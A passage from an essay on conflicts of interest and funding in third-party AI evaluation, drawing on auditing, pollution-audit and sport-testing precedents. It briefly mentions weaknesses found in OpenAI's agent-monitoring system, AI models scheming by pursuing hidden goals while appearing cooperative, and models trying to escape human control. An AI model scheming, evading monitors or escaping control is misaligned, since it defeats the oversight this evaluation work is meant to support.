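Outsiders can't judge between these accounts without seeing the investigation. Both could be partly right, since a researcher can break a confidentiality rule while telling an evaluator something it needs to know. OpenAI was also still allowing outside criticism. On 22 October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit, had spent three weeks testing the system that monitors OpenAI's AI agents and found several new weaknesses.

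Whoever is right, an employee who isn't sure what the rules allow will now tell METR less. OpenAI could reduce this effect by writing down what its staff may tell the four assessors, and by letting staff talk to them without a manager present.

### Evaluators with something else to sell

Accenture has the clearest commercial conflict. It helps businesses adopt AI, and in December 2025 it formed a group with Anthropic to sell those businesses services built on Anthropic's model, Claude. A damaging evaluation of Claude would make those services harder to sell. Yet Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, has the job of testing Anthropic's models and safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund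 independent evaluation and no standard for what embedded evaluators should see or report.

Goodfire, one of OpenAI's assessors, is partly owned by a competitor, Anthropic, which invested in it in 2025. The stake is small, but OpenAI could cite this conflict of interest to dismiss a critical report.

Apollo worked with OpenAI on a method for training models not to scheme (pursue hidden goals while appearing cooperative), then tested how well the method worked. It also develops commercial software for monitoring AI agents. Gray Swan tests developers' safeguards and sells its own. None of this is improper, and people who build defences often know best where those defences fail. But an evaluator who helped design a remedy has a reason to hope it works, and one with a product to sell gains from finding problems that the product solves. A company that sells both a detector and a rewriting tool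 has similar incentives, although the evaluator's second product is usually meant to make AI safer.

### AEF-1 and "Frontier AI Auditing"

Eight organisations, including METR, Transluce and SecureBio, founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025. Its first standard, AEF-1, recommends basic terms for agreements between evaluators and developers. As Brundage and colleagues describe it, evaluators' pay may not depend on their results, and they must disclose possible conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the developer. They must also be free to choose their own methods instead of checking only what the developer proposes. The standard would help evaluators refuse bad contracts, but the forum can't make developers offer these terms.

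*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes stricter rules, under which an auditor would avoid depending on any one client for a material share of its income and would keep its auditing strictly apart from consulting. People who move between developers and auditors would wait through a cooling-off period before working on a related audit. A lead auditor would hold no shares directly in the company under audit, and everyone else on the team would disclose theirs. Standard contracts would make it harder for a developer to shop around for the friendliest auditor.

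Brundage and colleagues concede that some of these rules would be hard to apply strictly, because only a few hundred people evaluate frontier models full-time. Many of the best-qualified candidates have worked for a developer and still hold its shares, which are hard to sell quickly if the company is private. As a compromise, they would let recent employees do narrow technical jobs on audits led by someone else. The lead auditor could still become a front for the subcontractor who does the real work. Making lead auditors sign their findings should help, as it has in financial auditing.

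The paper's contributors include staff from METR, Apollo and Transluce, which could all get more business if audits became mandatory for developers. This is a reason to be careful with the paper's claims about how much auditing the world needs, but less of a reason to doubt the independence rules, which would mostly restrict the auditors.

### Why the income limit is hard to meet

In other professions, a client often counts as too important once it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. If all clients pay the same, a firm needs at least ten to meet the 10% limit and seven to meet the 15% limit.

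Frontier AI may not have that many developers. Suppose there are ten, each hires one auditor and they all pay equal fees. An auditor would need all ten as clients to meet the 10% limit, so the market could support only one auditor. The 15% limit would also allow only one, because an auditor would need at least seven clients, leaving at most three for a second. To support three auditors at 10%, every developer would have to hire all three. In practice the largest developers would also pay more, which makes the limit still harder to meet.

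An auditor that received $6 million a year from one developer would need $54 million a year from other sources to meet the 10% limit, or $34 million to meet the 15% limit. Auditing smaller AI companies would bring in some of this. Consulting could bring in much more, but it would make another independence rule harder to meet. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit but don't propose a figure.

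Large firms can meet the limit without being independent. If Anthropic's entire $1 billion went to Accenture over five years, it would be about 0.3% of Accenture's revenue, which is around $70 billion a year. The energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $52 million in 2000, less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue. Andersen still approved accounts that hid much of Enron's debt. The partners who handled Enron depended on it far more than the firm did, so a limit should probably apply to the team or office that does the work.

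### When polluters stopped choosing their auditors

The best experiment on paying auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants that could pollute heavily had to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to change these rules for only some plants (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

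They randomly divided 473 plants into two groups for two years. The 240 plants in the comparison group kept choosing and paying their own auditors. For the other 233, the researchers changed several things at once:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool, set high enough to cover the cost of a proper audit.
- Independent technical staff returned to a random selection of plants soon after the audit and repeated some of the measurements.
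- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the repeat measurements earned more.

The old system had worked badly. Auditors in the comparison group reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Even if every violation the auditors reported was real, a plant with a clean report still had about a 56% chance of being over the limit, compared with 59% for all plants.

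Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant had met a limit. Some auditors audited plants in both groups in the same season, and they reported more truthfully on the plants that hadn't hired them. So the improvement came from the incentives, not just from replacing dishonest auditors.

The plants' emissions then fell by about 0.21 standard deviations relative to the comparison group. Most of the reduction came from the heaviest polluters, which makes sense because the regulator was most likely to punish extreme violations. In 2015 Gujarat adopted random assignment for its audit scheme.

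The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Without repeat measurements, a central pool might have removed auditors' reason to please the plants without giving them a reason to visit. The bonus for accuracy made pay depend on the auditor's work without rewarding a pass or a fail.

AI evaluation lacks an agreed way to measure what matters, which the Gujarat scheme needed in order to work. Anyone with the right equipment can remeasure the soot in a chimney. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, warns that talk of "auditing" AI companies is premature given the state of the science. She argues that developers rarely make claims precise enough to verify, and that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful model would try to escape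 human control. Two honest evaluators could disagree about whether a model would do so, and a recheck wouldn't show which was more accurate. Rechecks would work better for narrower questions, such as how often a model complies with dangerous requests.

### Accountants who also sell advice

Accounting firms have long sold consulting to the companies whose accounts they check. More than half of what Enron paid its auditor, Andersen, in 2000 was for other work. In 2002 the Sarbanes-Oxley Act banned American auditors from selling many such services to companies they audit. Research on whether those services made audits worse is mixed.

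Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002) found that companies that paid their auditors more for non-audit services were more likely to narrowly meet profit forecasts and made larger unexplained adjustments to their accounts. Both can be signs of manipulated profits. Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew (2003) showed that these results depended heavily on how researchers adjusted for a company's performance. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) found no sign that these fees made auditors less willing to warn that a struggling client might fail.

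Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004) studied companies that had to correct their published accounts. They found no consistent link between these corrections and the fees companies paid their auditors to design financial systems, one of the services that Congress banned auditors from selling to companies they audit. Companies that bought tax advice from their auditors had fewer corrections, perhaps because the auditors learned more about those companies.

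The prospect of selling a client more services may compromise an auditor more than the services it already sells. Causholli, Chambers and Payne (2014) found signs of weaker audits at companies that bought more consulting from their auditors the following year. An auditor hoping for such a contract has a reason to please the client now, and that incentive doesn't show up in this year's fees. A rule based only on an AI evaluator's current income from a client would miss the same incentive.

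None of these studies assigned consulting contracts at random, and companies that buy a lot of advice differ from those that don't, so the studies are weaker grounds for a ban than Enron's collapse seemed to be. But separating evaluation from consulting also makes a pass more believable to outsiders, who can see that an evaluator has a second business but not whether it affected the report. Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI is valuable, but Anthropic could still get it by using Accenture as an adviser and hiring someone else as the evaluator.

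### Could someone else pay?

Credit ratings give some evidence that who pays for an assessment affects its result. Moody's began charging the companies whose bonds it rated in 1970, while Standard & Poor's kept charging investors until 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's while investors were paying it, but its ratings rose to match Moody's once it also charged the companies.

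Brundage and colleagues list insurers, regulators, business customers and an industry-wide levy as possible sources of funding for AI audits, but recommend none of them. If developers had combined revenue of $100 billion, even a 0.1% levy would raise $100 million a year, more than the £66 million annual budget of the UK AI Security Institute.

If the developers ran the pool, they could fund the evaluators they found easiest to deal with, so the conflict of interest would remain. A regulator would be better placed to assign evaluators at random, but a government could threaten to cut the pool's money, as the dispute over WADA's dues shows. With so few evaluators, random assignment would sometimes pick one without the right skills, so the regulator might have to draw from a short list for each kind of risk.

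Insurers have a strong reason to want accurate audits, because they lose money when they underestimate a risk. But that reason extends only to losses they would have to pay. An insurer that has capped its liability at $500 million has little financial reason to distinguish an accident that costs $1 billion from one that costs $1 trillion, and METR mostly worries about the second kind.

Governments can test models themselves. The UK institute has more than 100 technical staff. Both it and CAISI have had deeper access to some unreleased models than most private evaluators, and neither needs a developer's money. But governments also want their own AI companies to succeed, and they buy those companies' products. In 2025 the US Commerce Department gave CAISI the job of both testing models and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".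 The Australian Institute of Sport had a similar conflict when it both trained and tested athletes. Government evaluators also publish relatively little, so outsiders may not find out when politics has softened a result.

Testing would therefore be more reliable if several evaluators with different weaknesses examined each developer's model. A nonprofit worries about losing access to models, a government body about displeasing its ministers, and a commercial firm about losing its next contract. These three are less likely to be lenient in the same ways than three firms that all depend on the developer's fees, provided each can publish without the others' approval.

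### Sport's laboratory rules applied to AI

The table compares AI practice in December 2026 with the main rules for accredited laboratories and the way sport uses them.

| Sport's rule | AI practice | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The athlete can't choose the laboratory | Developers choose their evaluators | Absent |
| Sports bodies and sports ministries may not run a laboratory | Third-party evaluators run themselves, but developers control their access | Partly met |
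| The laboratory controls its own analysis and reporting | AEF-1 calls for a free choice of methods, but developers can redact reports | Partly met |
| The laboratory doesn't work for athletes | METR takes no fees from developers, while Accenture has a business partnership with one | Partly met |
| Staff may not advise anyone on how to avoid a positive test | No rule covers all evaluators | Absent |
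| An outside body accredits laboratories and can suspend them | Brundage and colleagues have proposed one | Absent |
| Blind samples check the laboratory's work | Nobody routinely gives evaluators models with known, hidden faults | Absent |
| The laboratory handles a minimum number of samples from outside customers | No minimum exists, and there are few developers to supply the work | Absent |
| WADA can send a sample to a second laboratory | A second evaluator can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees | Partly met |
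| The laboratory must report new doping methods within 60 days | Evaluators often publish new findings, but by choice | Partly met |
| The laboratory doesn't decide the athlete's case | Evaluators don't decide whether to release a model, though the developer usually does | Met |
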